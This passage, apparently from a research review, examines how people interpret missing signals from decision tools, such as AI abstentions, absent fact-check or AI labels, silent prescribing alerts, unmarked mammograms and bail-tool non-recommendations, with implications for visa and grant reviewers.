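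But no group worked without the software, so the study cannot show whether abstention itself changed anyone's judgement. The task also has no default answer, so a missing suggestion favours neither "laptop" nor "jacket". When people check for an illness, a fault or a reason to refuse, the answer is "present" or "absent", and a blank looks much more like "absent". Reviewers of visa files or grant applications answer this kind of question, so the laptop study probably understates their risk.

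Papenmeier and colleagues also asked people how the software had influenced them. In the group that saw wrong suggestions, 56% said that it hadn't, even though that group did far worse than the others. Some of them may have been right about themselves, but as a group they judged the software's influence poorly. This matters for training because an instruction such as "don't let the tool sway you" relies on people noticing when it does.

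### What silence does to the next piece of advice

An abstention may also affect how people treat the tool afterwards. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest a retirement account. For each one, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. The control group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers tested for later effects on the last two decisions, when everybody got advice.

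The analysis included 455 of the 600 people recruited. Abstention had opposite effects on people who rated their own financial skills highly (roughly the top 30% on a short questionnaire) and on everyone else. The self-rated experts accepted the later advice 53.3% of the time if they had experienced abstentions, compared with 38.2% in the control group. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time after abstentions, compared with 73.4% in the control group. The difference in effect between experts and non-experts is statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts is not significant by itself.

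Abstention seems to have kept the experts from starting to ignore the AI's advice. When an expert's first answer was wrong, acceptance of advice in the control group fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later, although the advice was always sound. In the group with abstentions, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%, and the experts also found the AI less tiring to deal with. The effect varied with the experts' opinion of their own skill but not with their actual skill.

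This is useful for anyone who designs a tool for professionals, but it measures trust in the tool's later advice. It would be more relevant to know whether people took "No advice available" as a hint that their answer was fine or as a reason to think again. Participants could change their choice after seeing the message, and the experiment recorded whether they did. But Wolczynski and colleagues report only averages over the third to sixth decisions, which mix abstentions with ordinary advice.

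In the control group, which got advice on all four decisions, correct answers rose from 72% before the AI's response to 91% after it. In the other group, which got advice on two of the four, they rose from 73% to 83%, about half as much. That is roughly what would happen if people mostly kept their first answer when they got no advice. This is a guess, because the averages wouldn't show changes that cancelled out or switches between the two correct answers to each question.

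The results are harder to interpret because the instructions told the abstention group that the AI gave recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". Someone who believed this could reasonably take silence as reassurance. But a random draw decided when the AI abstained, so its silence carried no information about the answer. Wolczynski and colleagues treat the explanation and the silence as a single intervention, and expect that a different explanation would change people's behaviour.

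*Learning from AVA* (2026) studies an AI system for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when it lacks good evidence. In interviews, users reacted to this reply in different ways. One said that "'I don't know' is half of the answer to what I am looking for." Others took it as a cue to rephrase the question, and some felt that it left them without help.

### Headlines without a warning

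The largest experiments on unmarked items come from research on fake news. They used warnings from human fact-checkers, so they are evidence about how people interpret a missing warning, but not about AI. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people more inclined to believe the headlines without one.

In the first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. The others saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the 12 false headlines. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate).

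False headlines with a tag scored 0.187 on average, compared with 0.220 in the control group, so the warnings worked to some extent. But the average score rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was statistically clear but tiny, about a third the size of the warning's small effect. When the researchers asked some participants what they made of the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

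Trusting untagged headlines more isn't obviously a mistake. Only six of the 18 untagged headlines were false, so an untagged headline was more likely to be true than one chosen at random from the full set. Pennycook and colleagues use a formal model to show that a rational reader would also trust untagged headlines more, as long as the reader thinks fact-checkers might have checked them. The harm is that false headlines the fact-checkers never reached gain credibility along with the true ones.

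The second study had 1,568 participants and used a much more visible marker, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Participants learned at the start that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and they said whether they would consider sharing each story. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group. They would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, also compared with 29.8%, and 44.5% of the true headlines, compared with 40.9% in the control group.

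A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. Participants in this group read in the instructions that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. Pennycook and colleagues' model predicts that the implied truth effect will disappear in this case, because a missing stamp can no longer mean "checked and found true". The effect disappeared and slightly reversed. The odds that people would consider sharing an unstamped headline were about 20% lower than in the control group.

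That reversal is probably the most relevant result for officers and grant reviewers. Half of the unstamped headlines in this group were true, the same proportion as in the full set, so the missing stamp carried no information. Although the participants had a clear and correct explanation of what the missing stamp meant, they still marked those headlines down. This is how non-endorsement works, and it resembles how the clinicians responded to a deferral.

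The comparison is limited because people were deciding what to share rather than judging what is true. An unstamped story may also have looked like a poor choice beside stories with a guarantee. But a grant reviewer also sees unmarked applications beside recommended ones, and may have limited money to give out.

Unmarked headlines therefore gained credibility when the only labels were warnings, and lost it when some headlines also carried endorsements. Adding a positive label is a sensible way to stop people from trusting whatever an alarm has missed. But where reviewers are already too suspicious of unmarked files, it could make them more so.

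### Images without an AI label

Researchers have also looked for the same effect in the labels that social media platforms now attach to AI-generated images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone saw the same 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each one. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw "AI-Generated" labels and learned that the platform had a system for labelling images that might come from AI.

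The researchers had registered competing predictions. Labels might improve people's judgements by making them think harder, either about every post or only about the labelled ones. Or people might take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". The results favoured this last prediction. When labels were used, people were less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, as lawmakers hope. But they were also less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

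This is a clearer error than the one with headlines. Fact-checkers' warnings are about truth, so a missing warning is some evidence about whether a claim is true, whereas an AI label only describes how somebody made the picture. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI content in social media feeds, draws on research that separates labels describing how content was produced from labels warning that it may mislead. People in the survey apparently treated AI labels as warnings. They drew a conclusion about the claim from a missing label, even though labels were equally common on true and false claims in these posts and a missing one was therefore no evidence either way.

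Not every study finds that unmarked items gain credibility. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Hoes and colleagues in which measures against misinformation made people more suspicious of authentic information too. They also cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because they couldn't tell them apart. A warning can thus cause general distrust as well as reassure people about whatever it leaves out, and which effect is stronger may depend on how easily people can tell marked and unmarked items apart.

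Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people. Most thought labels would help them avoid deception, and some had not considered that the labeling system might make mistakes. Once mistakes came up, participants saw them as a serious threat to the whole idea of labeling, and they often worried more about unlabeled AI images than about human-made images mislabeled as AI.

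## What do clinicians miss when an alert does not come?

Medical students prescribing on a simulated hospital system missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions when the software wasn't checking their work. When the software was supposed to be checking but gave no alert for the dangerous drug, they missed 78%.

This evidence is about silent alarms, so it applies only by analogy to visa officers and grant reviewers, who face missing approvals. But both settings raise the question of whether people who know a tool makes mistakes can stop relying on its silence.

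In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave nine prescribing tasks to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each task had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could identify the errors using a standard drug reference built into the system.

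Every student did three tasks with no alerts, three in which an alert appeared for the unsafe drug and three in which it failed to appear. The researchers assigned tasks to these conditions at random, so the errors without an alert were no harder to spot than the others. They also randomised whether the tasks with no alerts came first or last, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Fatigue could, however, account for some of the extra misses when clinicians saw an AI defer.

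| Unsafe drugs that students missed | No alerts | Alert appeared | Alert failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 46% | 8% | 79% |
| Short list, with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% |
| Long list | 48% | 9% | 75% |
| All tasks | 49% | 8% | 78% |

The effect was similar for long and short lists, and it did not depend on whether the system interrupted students and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

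An imperfect alert system can still do more good than harm. If students always behaved as they did here, a system that caught more than about 41% of unsafe prescriptions would reduce the number that got through. But patients whose problem the system misses are worse off, because their doctor is less likely to notice it than a doctor without the system.

### What the students knew about the alerts

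Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should "always double check" with the drug reference. The students still missed 78% of the unflagged errors. All of them received this warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more without it.

The warning also gave them a good reason to trust silence. Suppose a student took "highly accurate" to mean that the software catches 95% of unsafe drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On a list of three drugs, one of them unsafe, each drug has a 33% chance of being the unsafe one, which falls to about 3% if the software doesn't flag it. But the alerts failed in half of the tasks that had them, and one in four of the unflagged drugs on the short lists was unsafe.

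The students' training was a short video that showed the alerts working correctly, and nobody told them which kinds of error the software looked for. Students who relaxed when no alert appeared drew a fairly sensible conclusion from misleading information, though they did disobey the instruction to check everything regardless.

Silence may not explain the whole increase in misses. In every task where the software missed the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alert about a safe one, and students wrongly left out the safe drug 64% of the time. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem on the list was solved and stopped looking. A test in which the software missed the unsafe drug without raising a false alert would show how much of the increase came from the false alert.

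The false alerts may also have been easier to check, because each included a link to the drug reference. Some students who overrode a false alert explained that the reference listed no such problem. When no alert came, students had to think of looking the drug up themselves. The error counts don't show whether they skipped the reference or opened it and overlooked the relevant line. A rule that makes people open the reference would not prevent "looking but not seeing", an effect Lyell and colleagues cite from earlier research in which people made errors even after viewing all the information they needed.

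In the tasks without alerts, the students knew that the software wasn't checking, and the researchers advised them to use the drug reference. The experiment therefore compares silence from a checker that seems to be working with an explicit notice that there is no checker. Students found 51% of the errors when they had the notice and 22% when the alert failed. Telling people that nothing has checked a case might be an inexpensive remedy, but a hospital can do this only if it knows that the checker is off.

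### Alerts that stopped working

Hospitals sometimes don't know what clinicians miss when an alert does not come. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which stopped an alert. One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can harm the thyroid. It stopped working after a change to the drug's internal code in another computer system. The other, a reminder to screen children for lead, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule.

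The thyroid fault dated from 2009, and staff noticed and fixed it in February 2013, according to ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses the causes of failures. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reported that they found it by chance during a demonstration. The reminder was due only after a patient had taken the drug for at least a year, which helped hide the fault at first. The researchers then reviewed the hospital's other alerts and found the other three faults. They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year.

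While the fault lasted, a doctor who saw no reminder could not tell from the screen whether the patient needed no test or the reminder had failed. The fault's duration does not show how many tests doctors forgot, since some may have ordered them from memory. But anyone who noticed a missing reminder must already have known that the test was due, so the doctors who depended on reminders were the least likely to notice the failure.

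Training can teach a doctor that alerts sometimes fail, but not which of several hundred alerts has failed this month. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* notes that an alert that fails to appear is particularly hard to detect. People may report a false alert because it annoys them, but when an alert is missing, they see nothing to report.

Faults of this kind have continued. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases from various health care organisations, including some in which an alert wrongly failed to appear. A common cause was that the rules treated creams, drops and similar products as if they entered the bloodstream. A reminder to start a drug might then fail to appear because the patient already uses it as an ointment.

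Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at a large hospital in the English Midlands. The prescribers said they expected the electronic system to prevent errors, and felt that this made them complacent. They also described dismissing warnings without thinking because there were so many. The same prescriber can dismiss every alert that appears and still feel reassured when none does.

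The interviews are evidence that some staff know about the problem, but they can't measure how often it leads to a mistake. Knowing about it is evidently not enough to prevent complacency, since the people who described it were still complacent.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Radiologists have worked for decades with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the rest unmarked. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, the FDA requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks, and they must not dismiss a finding because the software left it unmarked. In one study that the review cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. So many false marks give radiologists a reason to distrust the marks, but could also make an unmarked area more reassuring,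 because software that marks so much seems unlikely to miss anything.

Ordinary screening data can't easily show whether missing marks lead radiologists to miss cancers, because detection software tends to miss the same cancers that people find hard to see. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, for example, readers using such software re-examined films from 315 women with cancer and 861 without. In both groups, they were much more likely to recall a woman for further tests if the software had marked her films. The marks may have influenced the readers, but the readers and the software may also have independently picked out the same unusual tissue.

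Experimenters can avoid this by choosing which cancers the software marks. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) pasted the same few tumours onto normal mammograms, so that unmarked tumours were on the whole no harder to see than marked ones. Their participants had no medical background and learned to recognise the tumours before the experiment began.

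Kunar and Watson also varied the warning, in one of the few direct tests of whether a warning changes how people respond to silence. In their second experiment, 40 people each searched 200 mammograms, half of which contained a cancer. A red box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers. Another 20 cancers were on images with the box in the wrong place, and the other 20 were on images with no box. Half of the participants read that the boxes accurately predicted where the cancer was and that participants should use them. The other half read that people tend to rely on the boxes and "not search the mammogram properly", that the boxes were often wrong, and that participants should ignore them.

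Those who read the warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, but the warning made no significant difference when there was no box. A third experiment used the same instructions, but only 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, which is still far more than in real screening. In that experiment, the warning reduced false alarms but did not reduce missed cancers in any condition. In the first experiment, Kunar and Watson detected no effect from a milder warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss cancers if used incorrectly.

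The warning therefore had some effect on how people responded to wrong advice, but no clear effect on how they responded to silence. This may be because people can follow the instruction to "ignore the boxes" only when there is a box. On an unmarked image, they need to search harder, and they don't seem to have done so. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning took an average of 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 seconds for the others.

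With only 20 people in each group, the second experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit for unmarked cancers, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" only weakly. The comparison group also wasn't neutral, because its instructions praised the boxes. A paragraph of caution in a training manual probably won't make much difference, since even this large contrast in instructions had no clear effect on unmarked images.

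Everyone in these experiments saw some boxes, so we cannot tell from the results how many of the unmarked cancers people would have found without the software. Kunar and Watson cite two experiments that made this comparison, including an eye-tracking study by Drew and colleagues. In both, people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had never had it. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas that the software had not marked. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on incorrect CAD output as further evidence that people miss cancers because the software missed them. So the problem extends beyond students and people who have only just learned to spot a tumour.

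### A blank compared with an explicit all-clear

Seeing no message seems to reassure people less than seeing the words "cancer absent". In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 participants without specialist training looked for cancers in mammograms, with software results shown in a message beside the image. In two of the four experiments, a message appeared only when the software detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, so a cancer that the software missed was labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

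Participants missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the gap between their miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers was wider. All four experiments used the same mammograms, so harder images do not explain the difference. Participants missed the fewest cancers with the system that displayed "Cancer Present" when it detected a possible cancer and otherwise displayed nothing.

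However, when the software's only message was "Cancer Likely", people missed more cancers on images with the message than on images without it. Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for this. The experiments show that silence is safer than a false all-clear, but not that it is harmless, because there was again no group without software.

A low risk score for a ward patient who is about to deteriorate is equivalent to a false all-clear. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

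*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases. This separation improved by 53% to 67% when the predictions were most accurate and worsened by 96% to 120% when they were most misleading. A 100% decline means participants were equally concerned about both kinds of patient, and a larger decline means they were more concerned about patients who were not emergencies.

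The difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the collapse, because nurses working without the AI handled some of the same cases with ease. Displaying the relevant evidence didn't help either. The AI's notes could point to data that contradicted its own prediction, but nurses gave more weight to the prediction, which was shown as a solid red bar. Ohio State University concludes that brief training isn't enough to make such systems safe. That may be right, but the experiment varied what was on the screen and did not compare trained with untrained nurses.

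These participants were following wrong advice, but when no alarm sounds, staff have no score to mislead them. The patient may still get less attention, because staff are busy with the patients who do have alerts. This can happen even if every nurse on the ward knows that silence doesn't mean safety. To measure it, a hospital would need to record how often staff check patients who deteriorate without an alert, and compare this with how often similar patients are checked on wards that have no alert system. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients would be misleading, since those the software misses probably have subtler symptoms and would get help later anyway.

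### Scans tagged "normal"

The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Germany, and it involves both endorsement and non-endorsement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for further tests.

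The software, from the German company Vara, tagged 57% of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and left the rest untagged. An alert, called the safety net, appeared only if a radiologist had judged an examination clear and the software had rated it highly suspicious. When radiologists opened an untagged examination, they knew only that the software had not tagged it normal.

Before using the system, the radiologists had training that covered what the tags and alerts meant. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Unremarkable mammograms are presumably quicker to read even without AI, and the researchers could time only the radiologists who used the AI software, so we can't tell how much of the difference the tags caused. The software also offered a list of "normal" examinations to read quickly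 one after another, so the fast reading was partly by design.

The software rated every woman's mammograms, even when her radiologists did not use it. This allows a rough check on whether radiologists who saw the "normal" tag missed more cancers. The table covers only examinations that the software rated normal.

| Per 1,000 examinations rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
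|---|---|---|
| Sent to a conference | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Woman recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsy | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The radiologists who used the AI viewer sent about as many of these examinations to a conference as the others did, and slightly more of the women were recalled, but they found cancers at only a little over half the rate. One would expect this if the tag made them less careful, and Eisemann and colleagues themselves say that labelling examinations as normal "may exploit automation bias".

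The evidence for this is thin, though. The two columns contain only 45 cancers in total, so chance could have produced the gap. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" examinations in it and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. And the table leaves out any cancer that both radiologists missed, because it will be found only at a later screening or when the woman develops symptoms.

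Even if the gap is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers among the 155,000 "normal" examinations in the AI group. The safety net led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after adjusting for differences between the groups. When an all-clear is this accurate, relying on it somewhat too much does little harm on average, although the harm to the few women whose cancers are missed is severe.

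The untagged examinations are closer to the visa officer's problem. About 98% of the examinations in which radiologists found cancer were untagged, as were 43% of those in which they found none. That gives the missing tag a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Radiologists therefore had a reason to look harder when the tag was missing, but about 986 of every 1,000 untagged examinations led to no cancer diagnosis.

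Radiologists who used the AI viewer recalled 87 per 1,000 women with untagged examinations, excluding recalls that followed a safety-net alert, compared with 70 per 1,000 when neither radiologist used the viewer. About 16% of the women recalled with the viewer had cancer, compared with 18% of those recalled without it. So the missing tag may have made radiologists somewhat too suspicious. But these are raw figures from groups that differed in other ways, and radiologists using the viewer also recalled more women whose examinations were tagged "normal". After the researchers adjusted the figures, the overall recall rates with and without AI were almost the same.

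If the missing tag did make radiologists too suspicious, follow-up tests can correct the mistake. A recalled woman gets an ultrasound or another examination, which usually shows that she doesn't have cancer. If an officer refuses a visa out of the same suspicion, the applicant gets no such test.

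## What do bail courts do when the risk tool makes no recommendation?

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants before trial without asking for money. Judges became more lenient towards those defendants and treated the others, for whom the state made no recommendation, about as they had before.

This evidence about non-endorsement comes from real decisions, and it is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries about the effect of a missing approval. But Kentucky's judges could tell exactly why a recommendation was missing, which a visa officer often can't. The judges were also already so strict with defendants who got no recommendation that they had little room to become stricter.

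### From a criminal record to a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court, which is called release on recognizance, or may set money bail, which keeps people in jail if they can't pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before the trial.

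Pretrial tools are usually simple point systems that researchers fitted to past cases. The version Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013 had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, the lack of a verified local address added two, and an earlier felony conviction added one. Totals from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee described the case to a judge by phone. The judge might hear the risk level, but not the points, and decided within a few minutes.

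The score predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, but it does not determine what the judge should do, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14, which covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. A defendant without a recommendation was therefore among the riskiest tenth. If the legislature had chosen a cut-off of 4, which would have matched what judges were already doing, a defendant without a recommendation would have been fairly typical.

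### The Kentucky comparison, step by step

Courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so researchers can't tell which changed judges' decisions. Kentucky already had predictions when it introduced recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this to isolate the effect of the recommendations, with court records on about 131,000 cases.

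Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the law, when these cases gained a recommendation, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, whose cases did not gain a recommendation.

But these groups are very different, so Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to release a defendant who scored just under the cut-off than one who scored just over it. The recommendation doesn't explain all of that gap, because those just over the cut-off were also labelled "high risk" and more of them had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges released only 16% of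 defendants with a score of 14 in this way, so 6.2 points is a rise of about 40%.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss risk levels, which had been optional. If some judges had previously decided without hearing the level, part of the 6.2 points could come from the level rather than the recommendation. To check, Albright measured the gap at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

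As a further check, Albright examined people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had a score of zero. Judges hardly need a tool to recognize these people as low risk, but their rate of release without money bail also rose after the law, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Did the defendants without a recommendation lose out?

These estimates are differences between groups, so they can't show by themselves which group's treatment changed. The estimated "effect of the recommendation" would also have been positive if judges had become harsher towards high-risk defendants and changed nothing else.

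The raw rate of release without money bail was nearly the same before and after the law for high-risk defendants, but rose for those just below the cut-off. On this evidence, judges became more lenient when the tool made a recommendation but no harsher when it made none.

That conclusion rests on limited data. The period before the law lasted less than three months, and high scores were rare. For example, only 22 defendants in that period had a score of 18. A modest change in how judges treated high-scoring defendants would be hard to detect.

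A flat release rate could also hide two changes that cancelled out. The legislature passed the law to reduce the number of people in jail, and if that made judges more lenient in general, releases of high-risk defendants should have gone up. The missing recommendation may have prevented that rise. But judges also had to hear the words "high risk" in every such case for the first time, which should have pushed releases down. The study design can't separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of the label, because every defendant without a recommendation also had the label.

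The outcome measure is also coarse. Albright recorded whether a judge required money or detention, so a judge who began setting bail at $5,000 instead of $1,000 would not show up as harsher.

At a score of 14, judges were already refusing lenient bail about five times out of six. Canadian officers, by contrast, approve most of the visitor-record applications that their tool leaves unapproved. If a blank makes those officers suspicious, their refusals have much more room to increase.

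The most important difference is that judges in Kentucky didn't need to interpret the blank. A judge who had heard "high risk" and knew the law could work out that there would be no recommendation, so its absence added no information (its likelihood ratio was 1 once the judge knew the risk level). The study therefore shows that judges did not visibly overreact to a blank with a public explanation, but not how they would have reacted if the legislature had kept the cut-off secret.

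Albright also cites David Hausman's research on US immigration detention. After Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool, its release rate fell by 50%. This result is far more worrying, because officials used to see an endorsement for some people and no longer did. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may explain only part of the fall.

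Bail also differs from grants because judges can release one defendant without having to detain another. Albright contrasts this with housing for homeless people, where the supply is fixed and a risk score can only change who gets it. A grant panel also has a fixed supply. If a "recommended" label increases an application's chances by 30–40% and the budget stays the same, the extra money must come from applications without the label, even if no reviewer thinks any worse of them.

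### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision, even when the judge already knows the risk level, because it makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the judge was wrong, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This pushes judges towards harshness. A recommendation to release offsets some of that pressure because, as Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

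In an invented example, a judge expects 10 units of blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and considers money bail as bad as 1 unit of blame on average, because it may jail someone needlessly. The judge will release anyone whose chance of committing a crime is below 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame to 5 units, that limit rises to 20%. The judge will then release a defendant with a 15% chance if there is a recommendation but set money bail if there isn't, although the judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases.

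In Albright's model, blame stays the same for defendants who have no recommendation, so judges should treat them as before, and the Kentucky figures fit that. But the assumption may not hold everywhere. A reporter could ask why a judge released someone whom the state's own tool did not recommend for release. If that possibility raised the expected blame from 10 units to 12.5, the limit would fall to 8%, and a defendant with a 9% chance would now get money bail even though no one's opinion of the defendant had changed.

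Some anecdotal evidence supports this, although it involves warnings rather than missing recommendations. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites New York judges who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

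*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides stronger evidence from bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Some judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police had arrested someone on pretrial release for a serious violent offence. Albright reads this as possible evidence that judges fear blame. Angelova and colleagues treat it as a mistake about risk, in which judges overreact to a vivid but uninformative event, though both explanations could be true.

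Other explanations also fit the Kentucky results. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they respect the law. It may also have worked as a default, since judges had to give a reason to depart from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Or judges may have learned something from it. "Moderate risk" is vague, and a judge who hears that the state would release moderate-risk defendants may conclude that they are safer than the label suggests. The rise among people with a score of zero counts against this last explanation, because judges had little left to learn about them, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

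Teaching officers that a blank is uninformative can correct a mistaken belief, but it won't help an officer who already believes this and refuses the application to be on the safe side. An official rule that a missing AI approval is no reason to refuse might help that officer, who could cite it if later asked to defend approving the applicant. The rule would offer this protection even if it changed nobody's mind, provided that officers trusted their managers to stand by it.

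### New York's middle category

One output of New York City's tool comes close to silence. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a non-profit that interviews people after arrest, scores them from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to return to court. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for things like missed court dates, recent convictions or having no phone number. The score and the charge together determine the recommendation, which is "recommended" for release on recognizance, "consider all options" or "not recommended".

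"Consider all options" applies only to felonies. It gives the judge no direction, but the judge still sees the score and an estimate of how many people with that score return to court. "Not recommended" is an explicit negative. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports what judges did after each output between November 2019 and March 2020.

| Output | Violent felony: released on recognizance | Violent felony: bail set | Non-violent felony: released on recognizance | Non-violent felony: bail set |
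|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 44% | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| Consider all options | 14% | 61% | 35% | 26% |
| Not recommended | 9% | 61% | 22% | 30% |

(Most of the remaining defendants got supervised release, in which a program keeps in contact with them.)

For violent felonies, judges treated the middle group almost exactly like the group with a negative recommendation, and set bail equally often. But among those whom judges released, 83% of the middle group had made all their court appearances so far, compared with 94% of those with a recommendation and 54% of those with a negative one.

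Those figures make the middle group look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only people judges chose to release and include many unfinished cases. CJA's two-page *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) estimates that 62 to 72 of every 100 people with the scores that can lead to "consider all options" would make every appearance, compared with 83 to 96 for higher scores and 30 to 48 for lower ones. The middle group is therefore about halfway between the other two, but judges still treated its violent felony cases as if they were in the lowest-scoring group.

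Later data suggest that much of the gap comes from differences between the defendants, rather than from judges taking "consider all options" as advice against release. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, analysed 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. Among people with violent felony charges whom the tool recommended for release, judges released 39% of those with a perfect score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. Most of the decline therefore happens before the recommendation changes, and judges are probably responding to the score or to the record behind it.

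The 17% is only three percentage points above the 14% for the middle group in the earlier data, but the gap in any one year is probably wider because judges were more lenient then. A better test would be to compare violent felony defendants who scored 18 with those who scored 19, since only a score of 19 gets a recommendation, and to check whether any gap appeared when the current tool replaced the old one in late 2019.

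The tool's handling of violent charges could also lead judges to count the charge twice, once for the charge itself and once because the tool makes no recommendation. A person with 17 points gets a recommendation for release if the charge is a non-violent felony, but "consider all options" if it is a violent one. Goh and colleagues say this builds in an assumption that judges will want more certainty before releasing someone on a violent charge. People facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to return to court, so the different treatment doesn't reflect a greater risk of absence.

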